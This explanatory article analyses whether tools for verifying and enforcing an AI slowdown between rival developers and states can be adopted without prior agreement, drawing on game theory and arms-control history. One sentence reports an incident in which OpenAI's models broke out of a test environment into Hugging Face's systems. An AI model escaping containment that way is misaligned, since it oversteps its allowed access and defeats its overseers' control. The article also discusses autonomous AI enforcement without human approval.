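# Whether coordination technology can be adopted without prior coordination

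## What coordination technology is and why its adoption is disputed

Coordination technology means tools that help parties find, check, enforce or commit to agreements. The tools range from devices that monitor computer chips to software that negotiates on its owner's behalf. Much of the current interest comes from the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in which many competitors say they would slow down if their rivals did too. Supporters think that good enough tools would let these rivals make an agreement they can't make today. Critics answer that rivals must already agree on a great deal before the tools can work, so the technology can be adopted only after the hardest coordination is done.

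### Two developers, two games

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are about equally strong. Each thinks its systems are improving faster than anyone can test them, and each would rather both slow down than both continue at full speed. Neither can see into the other's data centers. Either could easily promise to slow down, but a developer that broke its promise might train a stronger model for months before outsiders noticed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two standard models for this situation.

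In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, because a developer that races while its rival slows takes the market. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. So A races either way. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed.

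In the assurance game, each player cooperates if confident that the other will. Here a developer prefers a mutual slowdown to winning, perhaps because it expects the winner to lose control of what it built.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best to slow if the other slows, but still does best to race if the other races. If A thinks that B will slow with probability p, A expects a payoff of 4p + (1 − p) from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing is better when p is above one half. This threshold rises as being left behind becomes worse. If A gets −5 instead of 1 for slowing alone, A has to be more than seven-eighths sure that B will slow.

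Coordination is much easier to support with a tool in the second game, where a believable report that B has slowed gives A enough reason to slow too. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect report changes nothing by itself, because A still prefers the 4 it gets from racing to the 3 it gets from slowing when it knows B has slowed. The report has to lead to a consequence, such as B going back to racing, and A has to think detection is likely enough that cheating isn't worth it.

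People close to the industry disagree about whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), said they are, because everyone may be safer if all slow together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), disagrees. Irving thinks the situation is so dangerous that continuing is irrational even for a lab acting alone, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. He grants that this depends on how large the danger is. Mowshowitz does not yet agree, but wrote that he was a lot less confident about it than two weeks earlier. Probably no single payoff table fits every developer, because the payoffs depend on how likely a developer thinks disaster is, and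 developers disagree about that. A lab that would willingly slow down if others did may also be unable to tell whether its rival would do the same, and its behavior would then look the same from the outside as that of a lab in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three families of tools

Verification tools check whether a party is doing what it agreed or claimed to do. The party being checked is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) outlines tools that near-term AI could make possible. One is "confidential monitoring and verification", in which an AI system acts as an intermediary for a deal that depends on highly sensitive information, without disclosing that information directly to the other side.

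Commitment tools penalize breaking a promise or make it impossible. In escrow, an old example, two developers each leave a large deposit with a third party and forfeit it if they break the deal. A promise can also be conditional, binding only if specified others make or keep a matching one. Forethought's overview has no separate sketch for commitment tools.

The third family helps parties find terms or settle disputes over them. In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, software bargains for each party through a neutral system that can use confidential information from both, and finds complicated deals in minutes. Its arbitration sketch describes a fast, cheap and neutral adjudicator. A simpler tool, "fast facilitation", shows a group where its members agree and disagree.

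Forethought uses the label "coordination tech" only for facilitation, negotiation and a matchmaking network, and puts monitoring and arbitration under "assurance and privacy". The wider sense, which includes both groups, suits the dispute over adoption better because most of that dispute is about monitoring. The families also depend on one another. An escrow agent can't pay out until someone verifies that a breach took place, and a verifier's finding is of little use if the parties can't settle disagreements about what it means.

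### The claim and the objection

Supporters argue that if both developers already prefer a mutual slowdown, they lack only a way to know what the other is doing, and neither has to become more generous or trusting. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment and so has a stake in the answer, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification can let the two countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. Under its proposal, outsiders would check a few narrow claims instead of getting open access to a developer's data centers. They might check that a group of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Customer data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, would stay private. Amodo expects intelligence services,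 whistleblowers and audits to provide some of the verification. If the checks really are that narrow, accepting them does a developer little harm compared with an unrestrained race, so each side can accept them out of self-interest.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that serious diplomatic talks require only that both governments understand how bad a loss of control over AI would be, not that they trust each other. This is a weaker claim than Amodo's, because two governments can talk without letting anyone's equipment into a data center.

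The objection can start from the word "trusted" in Forethought's descriptions, where automated negotiation runs through "trusted neutral systems" and confidential monitoring through "trusted intermediaries". The same rivals who could not agree to slow down must agree on an intermediary. They must also settle what counts as a breach, admit inspectors or devices to buildings that hold their most valuable secrets, and believe readings from equipment that an adversary may have built or tampered with. Each of these steps needs its own agreement, made under the same suspicion as the main one. Each also tempts rivals to free-ride, since everyone gains if a checking institution exists but would rather let others bear the burden. A critic will say that the only rivals who could install the technology are those who hardly needed it.

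Some of the evidence for this comes from the technology's supporters. Amodo writes that it needs companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim. The Center for American Progress warns that key groups may not engage with the idea until Washington or Beijing treats a slowdown as at least possible.

The first half of the critics' dilemma is weaker than the second. Rivals can often reach a small agreement when they can't reach a large one, just as two firms can agree on an accountant without agreeing on the price of a merger. So the regress can stop, but whether it does depends on the particular tool and the particular rivals.

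### Four questions to put to every tool

"Prior coordination", the joint agreement or trust that must exist before anyone can use a tool, covers several different demands. It helps to ask about them separately:

1. Who must build the tool?
2. Who must install it?
3. Who must trust its output?
4. Who must act on the result?

Amodo's pilot project shows that using a technology can require much more prior coordination than building it. The firm is fitting network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing between machines, to a rack of NVIDIA's H200 AI chips. The taps are meant to support recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of a data center's recorded work to check that it was what the operator declared. Building the pilot required no agreement between rivals, but installing the same taps in a Chinese data center would require the consent of its operator and, realistically, of the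 Chinese government. American officials would have to trust that the taps catch all the relevant traffic, and Chinese officials would have to trust that they send no other data abroad. When a sample fails to match, someone must decide whether the cause is a fault or cheating, and be willing to act.

For this tool, the critics are wrong about the first question but seem right about the other three. By contrast, a state can build and launch its own satellite and believe its pictures without asking anyone, although the pictures show only the outsides of buildings. Whether adoption requires prior coordination therefore depends on the tool and on which of the four questions is being asked. The answers also come at different times, because engineers can finish building a tool years before any government has to act on a reading, and the politics may improve or worsen in the meantime.

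### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter that asks for tools of this kind. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user made on the evening of 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134, 267 were anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

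Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* (2026). But only a small share of the workforce signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reprints an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

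The letter's only request is that Washington support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

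The argument for tools as well as restraint is that each company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone together. If a lab simply announced its own restraint, its rivals could not confirm it or be sure that others would follow. According to Nolan, this is why the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. In her comment on the letter, Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, added that deliberate pacing may never be necessary, but that nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis.

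The letter answers only part of the first of the four questions, by saying that governments should support building coordination technology. The signatories differed even on this. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms before the US government got involved. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote of attempting to build "the trust and infrastructure" for a slowdown. This implies that trust still has to be built, and critics of coordination technology would agree. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected the letter itself to help. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the labs see that the others also want to slow down. His reasoning holds only if the countries and labs are in an assurance game.

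Critics responded quickly, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected much of the published criticism. The most common complaint was that the signatories were asking the government to stop work that they could stop themselves. Irving's argument partly supports this complaint, but the complaint doesn't apply to anyone who really is in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected that a global gatekeeper would bind American companies and leave China unconstrained.

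Others found the request too vague or too weak. According to Mowshowitz, Tim Fist noted that the letter does not specify what form any intervention would take. Lauren Deason of Meta, who signed the letter, said the phrase about pacing needed much more clarity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted blunter language, including an option to stop outright. The vagueness let people with very different views sign, but it also postponed the questions of installation, trust and enforcement, on which they would be most likely to disagree.

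Other critics dispute the order of events. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research first and then negotiating an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and help produce a deal by showing China that the United States is serious. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by Mowshowitz, would start with a domestic industry consortium that has narrow exemptions from antitrust law and can enforce coordinated delays, and would deal with China later. The essay *America First* suggests that cooperation among American labs might be enough if foreign models depend heavily on capabilities that those labs have made public, but it acknowledges that this is speculation.

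China is the hardest case for all of them. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress. Taken literally, that is the position of a player in an assurance game who expects the other side to race. Chinese state television had by then said that, as a condition for talks, the United States must prove that its rules bind American companies before proposing rules for others, and should open those companies to third-party audits. The think tank considers this condition mostly met, citing existing American restrictions on model releases and an Illinois law that requires independent audits from January 2028. Beijing may not accept that reading, and those audits were more than a year away.

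## How better verification changes the incentive to keep an agreement

Rival developers would choose every month whether to slow down, each with some knowledge of what the other had done. In a prisoner's dilemma, this repetition allows the risk of being caught to deter cheating, because the fear of losing years of cooperation may outweigh the immediate gain. The case for verification tools rests largely on this deterrent, and a short calculation shows how likely detection must be for it to work.

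### How much detection is enough

Let T be a side's payoff in one period from cheating while the other keeps the agreement, R its payoff when both show restraint, and P its payoff when both race, with T > R > P. A period might be a month or a quarter. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a side values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Monitoring detects cheating with probability q in each period and reduces each side's payoff by c per period for as long as the agreement lasts. Assume that detected cheating ends the agreement and both sides then race forever.

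A side that always keeps the agreement gets R − c every period. Its discounted payoffs add up to

(R − c) + d(R − c) + d²(R − c) + … = (R − c)/(1 − d).

After a breakdown nobody pays for monitoring, and the same sum is P/(1 − d).

Now suppose one side cheats for a single period. It gets T − c instead of R − c, a gain of T − R. With probability q the other side catches it, and from the next period on it gets P instead of R − c. In today's terms that loss is d(R − c − P)/(1 − d). Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

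q · d(R − c − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

d·q·(R − c − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R).

It is enough to check whether a side gains from cheating for one period. A side that gets away with it faces the same choice again, so if it doesn't gain from cheating once, it doesn't gain from cheating for longer either.

Suppose a side's payoff each period is T = 5 if it cheats while the other complies, R = 3 if both comply, and P = 1 if both race, with a discount factor of d = 0.9. If monitoring doesn't reduce these payoffs, keeping the agreement forever is worth 30 and racing forever is worth 10. A side caught cheating loses that difference of 20 from the next period on, which is equivalent to losing 18 today, while cheating gains it only 2. Monitoring therefore needs to catch a cheat about one time in nine to deter cheating. If monitoring reduces each side's payoff by 1 per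 period, the agreement is worth less to both, so the loss from a breakdown falls to 9 and the required detection rate doubles.

| Change to the example | Detection rate needed per period |
|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 0.11 |
| Monitoring costs each side 1 | 0.22 |
| A 2% chance per period that a false alarm ends an honest agreement | 0.15 |
| d falls to 0.5 | 1.00 |
| T rises to 15 | 0.67 |
| T rises above 21 | No rate is enough |

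The top rows of the table support the case for verification. A tool that catches only one cheat in nine would still have about a 69% chance of catching a developer that cheated for ten periods in a row. Monitoring can also reduce T itself. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an analysis of on-site inspection, includes its effects on both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. A lab that has to hide its chips in small, scattered sites gains less from cheating than one that can use its main data center.

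The bottom rows are discouraging for agreements in a race that may end soon, because someone who expects it to end soon has little reason to value later periods, so d is low. Once T − R exceeds 18, even certain detection fails to deter cheating, because a cheat gains more in one period than it could ever lose afterward. AI may be such a case if the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this as a central assumption of people who want their country to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They doubt that the first country to build it would really dominate the rest, and they think racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too. If they are right, T is much lower than advocates of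 racing believe, but a government that isn't persuaded will still act on its own estimate of T.

### Inspection that reveals too much

The formula treats the cost of verification as a single number, but the money may matter less than what the inspecting side might learn, which is harder to estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the initial hardware for verifying a deal between the United States and China would cost single-digit billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He expects it to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

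Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because the monitoring needed to detect cheating can also expose a state's weaknesses. In their model, state B may secretly arm and state A may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough that A would probably catch B cheating, but not so much about B's weaknesses that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

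As an invented example, suppose a deal needs enough openness to catch 30% of violations. But any openness that catches more than 20% also shows A where to strike, so no level works. A device that catches as many violations but reveals half as much about everything else might raise the 20% limit to 40%. Any level of openness that catches between 30% and 40% of violations would then satisfy both sides.

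Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring gave away nothing of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The example above still has a ceiling of 18 because a cheat in the repeated game enjoys a full period of T even when detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman instead assume short periods and arming that usually takes many of them, so a perfectly informed rival starts to respond almost at once, and the cheat gains no more than it would in an open race. The ceiling is therefore a limit on how much a cheat can get done before the other side reacts, which was very little for battleships, since they took years to build, but could be a lot for AI.

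The historical cases fit the theory well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the dockyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the head of its navy worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". In Iraq after 1991, the sites that inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons.

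The clearest example of a less revealing tool comes from the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged the remaining transparency sufficient. But the sensor explains the American change of mind better than the Soviet one. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders gave way largely because they decided their generals were protecting incompetence more than military secrets.

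Satellites also helped because they could observe sites without anyone being let in. Talks on freezing the superpowers' strategic arsenals failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance for the success of the similar talks that followed. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that near-term research and policy can make later agreements more likely by reducing the costs and security concerns of verification. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Coe and Vaynman would predict this difficulty, since an inspector who examines the AI inside a weapon also learns about the weapon. Verification may be easier in data centers if the tools can, as their designers intend, confirm a few facts without exposing the models.

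### Cheaper deals

Verification may also make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist Robert Keohane made the classic version of this argument in "The Demand for International Regimes" (1982). By a regime, he meant a standing set of rules and procedures for one area of international life, such as trade. He started from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people who can bargain freely, with good information and clear legal rights, will find the deals that benefit them all. Governments bargain under much worse conditions, so they miss deals that both sides would prefer. A regime gives them better information about one another and a settled idea of what counts as a breach. Each further agreement also takes less work because they can reuse the regime's procedures.

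Keohane was explaining why self-interested states would want such institutions, so his argument supports the view that rivals can adopt verification without first becoming friends. But he also argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, which supports the skeptics. Regimes save effort only after someone has done the work of setting up the first one.

Supporters of AI agents, software that acts on a person's behalf, have since extended the argument. Seb Krier, in "Coasean Bargaining at Scale" (2025), argued that agents could negotiate large numbers of deals that people now find too expensive to attempt. Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation applies a similar idea to groups and organizations. If such negotiation works, two labs could compare thousands of possible slowdown terms without revealing their private priorities to each other, although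 they might still fail to agree on who should run the system or pay for it.

Easier bargaining does less to keep an agreement in force, and could even weaken it. The formula assumes that cooperation ends forever once cheating is detected. But after a breakdown both sides get 1 per period when they could get 3, so both have a reason to restore the agreement. Fast negotiating agents would make that easier, and a side that expects quick forgiveness has much less to fear from getting caught. If the sides in the example restored the agreement after five periods of racing, monitors would have to catch 27% of cheats per period to deter cheating, instead of 11%. If they restored it after two, the figure would be 58%, and after one, no detection rate would be enough.

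### After detection

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought detection was getting too much attention in the early nuclear age. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection may not deter a potential violator unless the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts the argument of his January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that a state thinking about cheating would consider how to escape the penalty as well as how to avoid discovery. The state might discourage the injured party from reacting, get around the reaction, or absorb it.

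To include this in the formula, let e be the chance that the injured side punishes a violation it has detected. Deterrence then depends on q times e, which has to reach 0.11 in the original example. Even monitors that caught every violation would fail to deter cheating if the injured side punished only one violation in ten. Better sensors raise q but don't directly raise e.

Iklé expected e to be low. An injured government might have other policies that it didn't want to endanger over a violation it could no longer reverse, and he thought world opinion faded too quickly to help much. He also distinguished military measures that only restore the situation before the agreement from those that leave the violator worse off than before it. A violator facing only restoration could think "heads you lose, tails we're even". That reasoning is a little too pessimistic when both sides value the agreement,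 because a cheat loses the difference between R and P when the race resumes. It is right about a state that never valued the agreement and signed in order to cheat. Deterring that state takes a harsher response, which Iklé warned would require a double sacrifice from the injured side, because it must spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race.

Forty years later Roberts found a mixed record. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling suspected violations. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to change North Korea's course in the 1990s, though North Korea tested a nuclear weapon five years after Roberts wrote. But Roberts described difficulties that Iklé had not foreseen. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons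 in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, many American allies did not believe the evidence. States that were not directly threatened by a violation showed little interest in punishing it. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than act on it.

If both sides had approved a verification device in advance, its readings would be harder to dismiss as one government's propaganda. But governments that want to avoid a confrontation could still call a reading a malfunction.

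### Agreements that ask little

Some scholars of international law would find this emphasis on punishment misplaced. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others observed that states generally keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of capacity or social and economic change, and thought the best remedies were consultation, technical help and transparency. They also thought a high chance of discovery would deter deliberate cheating even without sanctions. If so, better verification could prevent most deliberate cheating on its own.

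Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties is high but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They compared that reasoning to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in both, and decides that one district's 75% cut in rehearsals did no harm. The orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect everyone to violate. High compliance may only show that most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway.

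Downs and his co-authors measured the "depth" of an agreement by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise do. Using a model of two countries' tariffs, they showed that deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Without a treaty, both countries set tariffs of 100%. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods can support a 5% reduction, but even the threat of an endless trade war can't support a reduction of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's payoffs, but the reason for the pattern is more general. In their model, as a treaty becomes deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit.

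Their argument implies that the good record of past treaties is weak evidence that an AI slowdown would hold, because a slowdown would require leading developers to give up a great deal. The argument applies most strongly to developers in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, where T is smaller than R, monitoring mainly has to reassure each developer that the others are complying. The argument also allows for an agreement that starts with small demands. If an agreement required so little that cheating gained only 0.2 instead of 2, the required detection rate in the example would fall from 11% to about 1%.

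### Enforcement in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed one of the deepest agreements anyone has worked out in detail. Its scenario, *AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China ban an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and so improve faster and faster, but keep building chips and data centers. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

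Mutually assured compute destruction is a proposal for enforcing the agreement without relying on goodwill. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the computing power that had accumulated since it began. New American data centers would be in places like Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and new Chinese ones in places like Canada. Chips could also require regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

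Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* supports the basic idea but argues that the threat might not work. One worry is speed. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Monitors that needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late. In the formula, T keeps rising for as long as the agreement lasts, and a cheat can achieve more and more before anyone reacts.

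Forethought's greatest concern is whether the injured country would carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation, but under Plan A the country that strikes first would be the one enforcing the treaty. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return, and that fear would discourage it from enforcing the treaty. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the United States from rebuilding quickly, and by the 2030s that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. It's also unclear whether such an exchange would help China. Each country would keep some older computing power out of reach, and Forethought calculates that China's total would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

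*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a dangerous AI project might be harder to detect than a missile launch. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each nuclear power knows that the other can see them. Without a comparable signal for AI, leaders might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree. Short of destruction, Plan A's only international procedure for settling disputes is to let the two presidents bargain and threaten. A government might also destroy the other's data centers for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example if its own economy depended on them less. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the status quo, and invited critics to suggest an improvement. That is a fair answer to someone comparing Plan A with an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing to a government deciding whether to put much of its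 economy within a rival's reach.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes the related objection that mutual vulnerability doesn't necessarily make two countries stable. He adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests, so the threat would depend on governments outside the original bargain.

One response is to take the decision away from people. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, quotes a suggestion that powerful AI systems could enforce promises that a rising state can't otherwise make believable. Forethought mentions a blunter version, in which highly reliable AI systems would bomb data centers after a violation without human approval. This would bring e close to 1 if everyone believed the threat, but it would make false alarms far more dangerous. Both governments would also have to trust the systems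 that decided what counted as a violation.

Forethought prefers to reduce the temptation to cheat. It would start by halting the growth of chips and data centers and let AI improve slowly through better software. A cheater would then have less computing power to exploit, so lighter punishments, which are more credible, might be enough. Forethought acknowledges that progress through more computing power is probably safer, because large models can reason in text people can read, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

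## Why adopting a tool can itself need collective action

Plan A's threat is hard to believe partly because carrying it out would also hurt the country that did so. Smaller punishments have the same weakness. Suppose six AI companies agree to slow down and one of them cheats. The other five gain if somebody takes the cheat to court, but whoever brings the case pays the lawyers and makes an enemy, so each would rather leave it to another. This is a second-order collective action problem, the problem of getting parties to pay for or accept the institution that would solve their first problem. It is the most precise version of the critics' objection, and experimenters have been testing it since the 1980s.

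### Punishment as a public good

A public good benefits everyone in a group, including members who didn't contribute to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational members of a large group won't contribute to such a good unless someone rewards them for contributing or punishes them for refusing. The sociologist Pamela Oliver pointed out in 1980 that someone has to provide the rewards and punishments too. Because everyone benefits from the cooperation that these rewards and punishments produce, they are also a public good, and members have the same reason to leave providing them to others.

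Oliver also noticed that rewarding cooperation costs a group more money as more members cooperate, while punishing defection costs little when everyone cooperates. Punishment is therefore better suited to agreements that need nearly everyone, such as a slowdown among leading developers. But she warned that punishment can create hostility that damages the cooperation it enforces.

The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Ostrom (1990) quotes in *Governing the Commons*, asked why a selfish worker would ostracize a colleague who refused to join the union. Ostracism has some downside for the worker who does it, and the benefit is spread over the whole workforce. The union could reward workers for ostracizing others, but then someone would have to provide those rewards, which is a third-order problem, and the same reasoning applies at every further level.

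### Why would anyone supply the institution?

Robert Keohane's account of international regimes explains why governments would want them. The political scientist Robert Bates thought explanations of this kind were incomplete. In *Contra Contractarianism* (1988), he accepted that people demand institutions because institutions make them better off, but asked why anyone supplies them. An institution meant to cure free-riding, he wrote, "is subject to the very incentive problems it is supposed to resolve". New rules benefit everyone they cover, so rational people will wait for somebody else to set them up.

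Bates thought the difficulty remains even in an assurance game. Several institutions might give both sides the confidence to slow down, but they won't suit both equally well. Suppose Washington wants monitoring devices on AI chips, which American companies design, and Beijing wants outside audits of AI companies (most of the leading ones are American). Either arrangement might work, and both governments might prefer either one to none. Each still has a reason to hold out for its favorite, and that alone could make the talks fail.

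Bates knew that real groups sometimes solve the problem, and looked for an explanation in the theory of repeated games. If players are slightly unsure about one another's payoffs, one of them can gain by signaling that it means to cooperate, in the hope that the others will respond. Bates concluded that trust and a sense of community help people to create institutions. Critics of coordination technology could cite this as support, since the trust has to come before the institution. But little trust is required, because a player needs only to think that the other side may be willing to cooperate, and a small early gesture can be enough to suggest it.

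Ostrom, a political scientist, studied people who share fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. She divided their task into supplying the rules, making believable promises to follow them, and monitoring one another. Without monitoring, nobody's promise is believable, and without believable promises, nobody has a reason to propose rules. Some of these groups had run their own institutions for centuries, even though this reasoning implies that they should never have got started. She thought theorists had become too pessimistic because they assumed that every shared resource puts its users in a prisoner's dilemma.

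Theorists often avoid this difficulty by introducing an outside enforcer. Ostrom called this sometimes a sleight of hand, because they don't explain why the enforcer would monitor or punish anyone. In firms and states, the organizer has a private reason to do the job well, because an entrepreneur keeps the profits and a ruler keeps the taxes. Amodo has an entrepreneur's reason to build verification equipment, which suggests that the equipment itself won't be hard to supply, but nobody stands to profit in the same way from organizing a treaty between the United States and China.

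Ostrom's farmers also had an answer to Elster's question. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take water in turn, and the next in line waits by the canal while the previous one finishes. Watching takes the waiting farmer little effort and protects his own water. Rival states have at least as strong a private reason to watch each other. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that they may be too eager to watch, since the inspected state worries about what else the inspectors will learn. Free-riding is therefore a poor explanation for a lack of monitoring between two great powers, though it better explains why nobody sets up an institution or punishes those who defy it.

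### Deciding whether to attend

Dixit and Olson (2000) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that a truly voluntary agreement has an earlier stage, in which each party decides whether to take part. Those who join then bargain at no cost and choose whatever is best for them as a group. Those who stay out pay nothing but still enjoy the result if it is a public good. The argument is a reply to Coase's view of free bargaining, which seems to imply that the parties could simply agree to set up an inspectorate that benefits everyone.

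Suppose six AI companies could set up an inspectorate that is worth 1 to each of them and costs 1.5 in total, split equally among the companies that attend the meeting. One company alone won't pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1, but two will split the cost because each pays 0.75 and comes out 0.25 ahead. A company's gain from attending therefore depends on how many of the other five attend.

| Others attending | Payoff if it attends | Payoff if it stays away | Gain from attending |
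|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |

Attending pays only if exactly one other company attends. If nothing distinguishes the companies, a natural prediction is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each attends with the same probability p and none can do better by changing its own behavior. A company will leave its choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it, so the expected gain from attending must equal the expected loss:

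¼ · 5p(1 − p)⁴ = ½ · 10p²(1 − p)³ + ⅜ · 10p³(1 − p)² + 3⁄10 · 5p⁴(1 − p) + ¼ · p⁵

The left side is the gain of 0.25 times the chance that exactly one of the other five attends. The terms on the right do the same for the losses when two, three, four or five attend. The solution is p ≈ 0.1756, so each company attends about 18% of the time. At least two of the six attend with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵ ≈ 0.28.

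Bargaining is free and an inspectorate would leave the six companies 4.5 better off in total, but they fail to get one 72% of the time. Each company's expected payoff is about 0.21, compared with 0.75 if all six attended.

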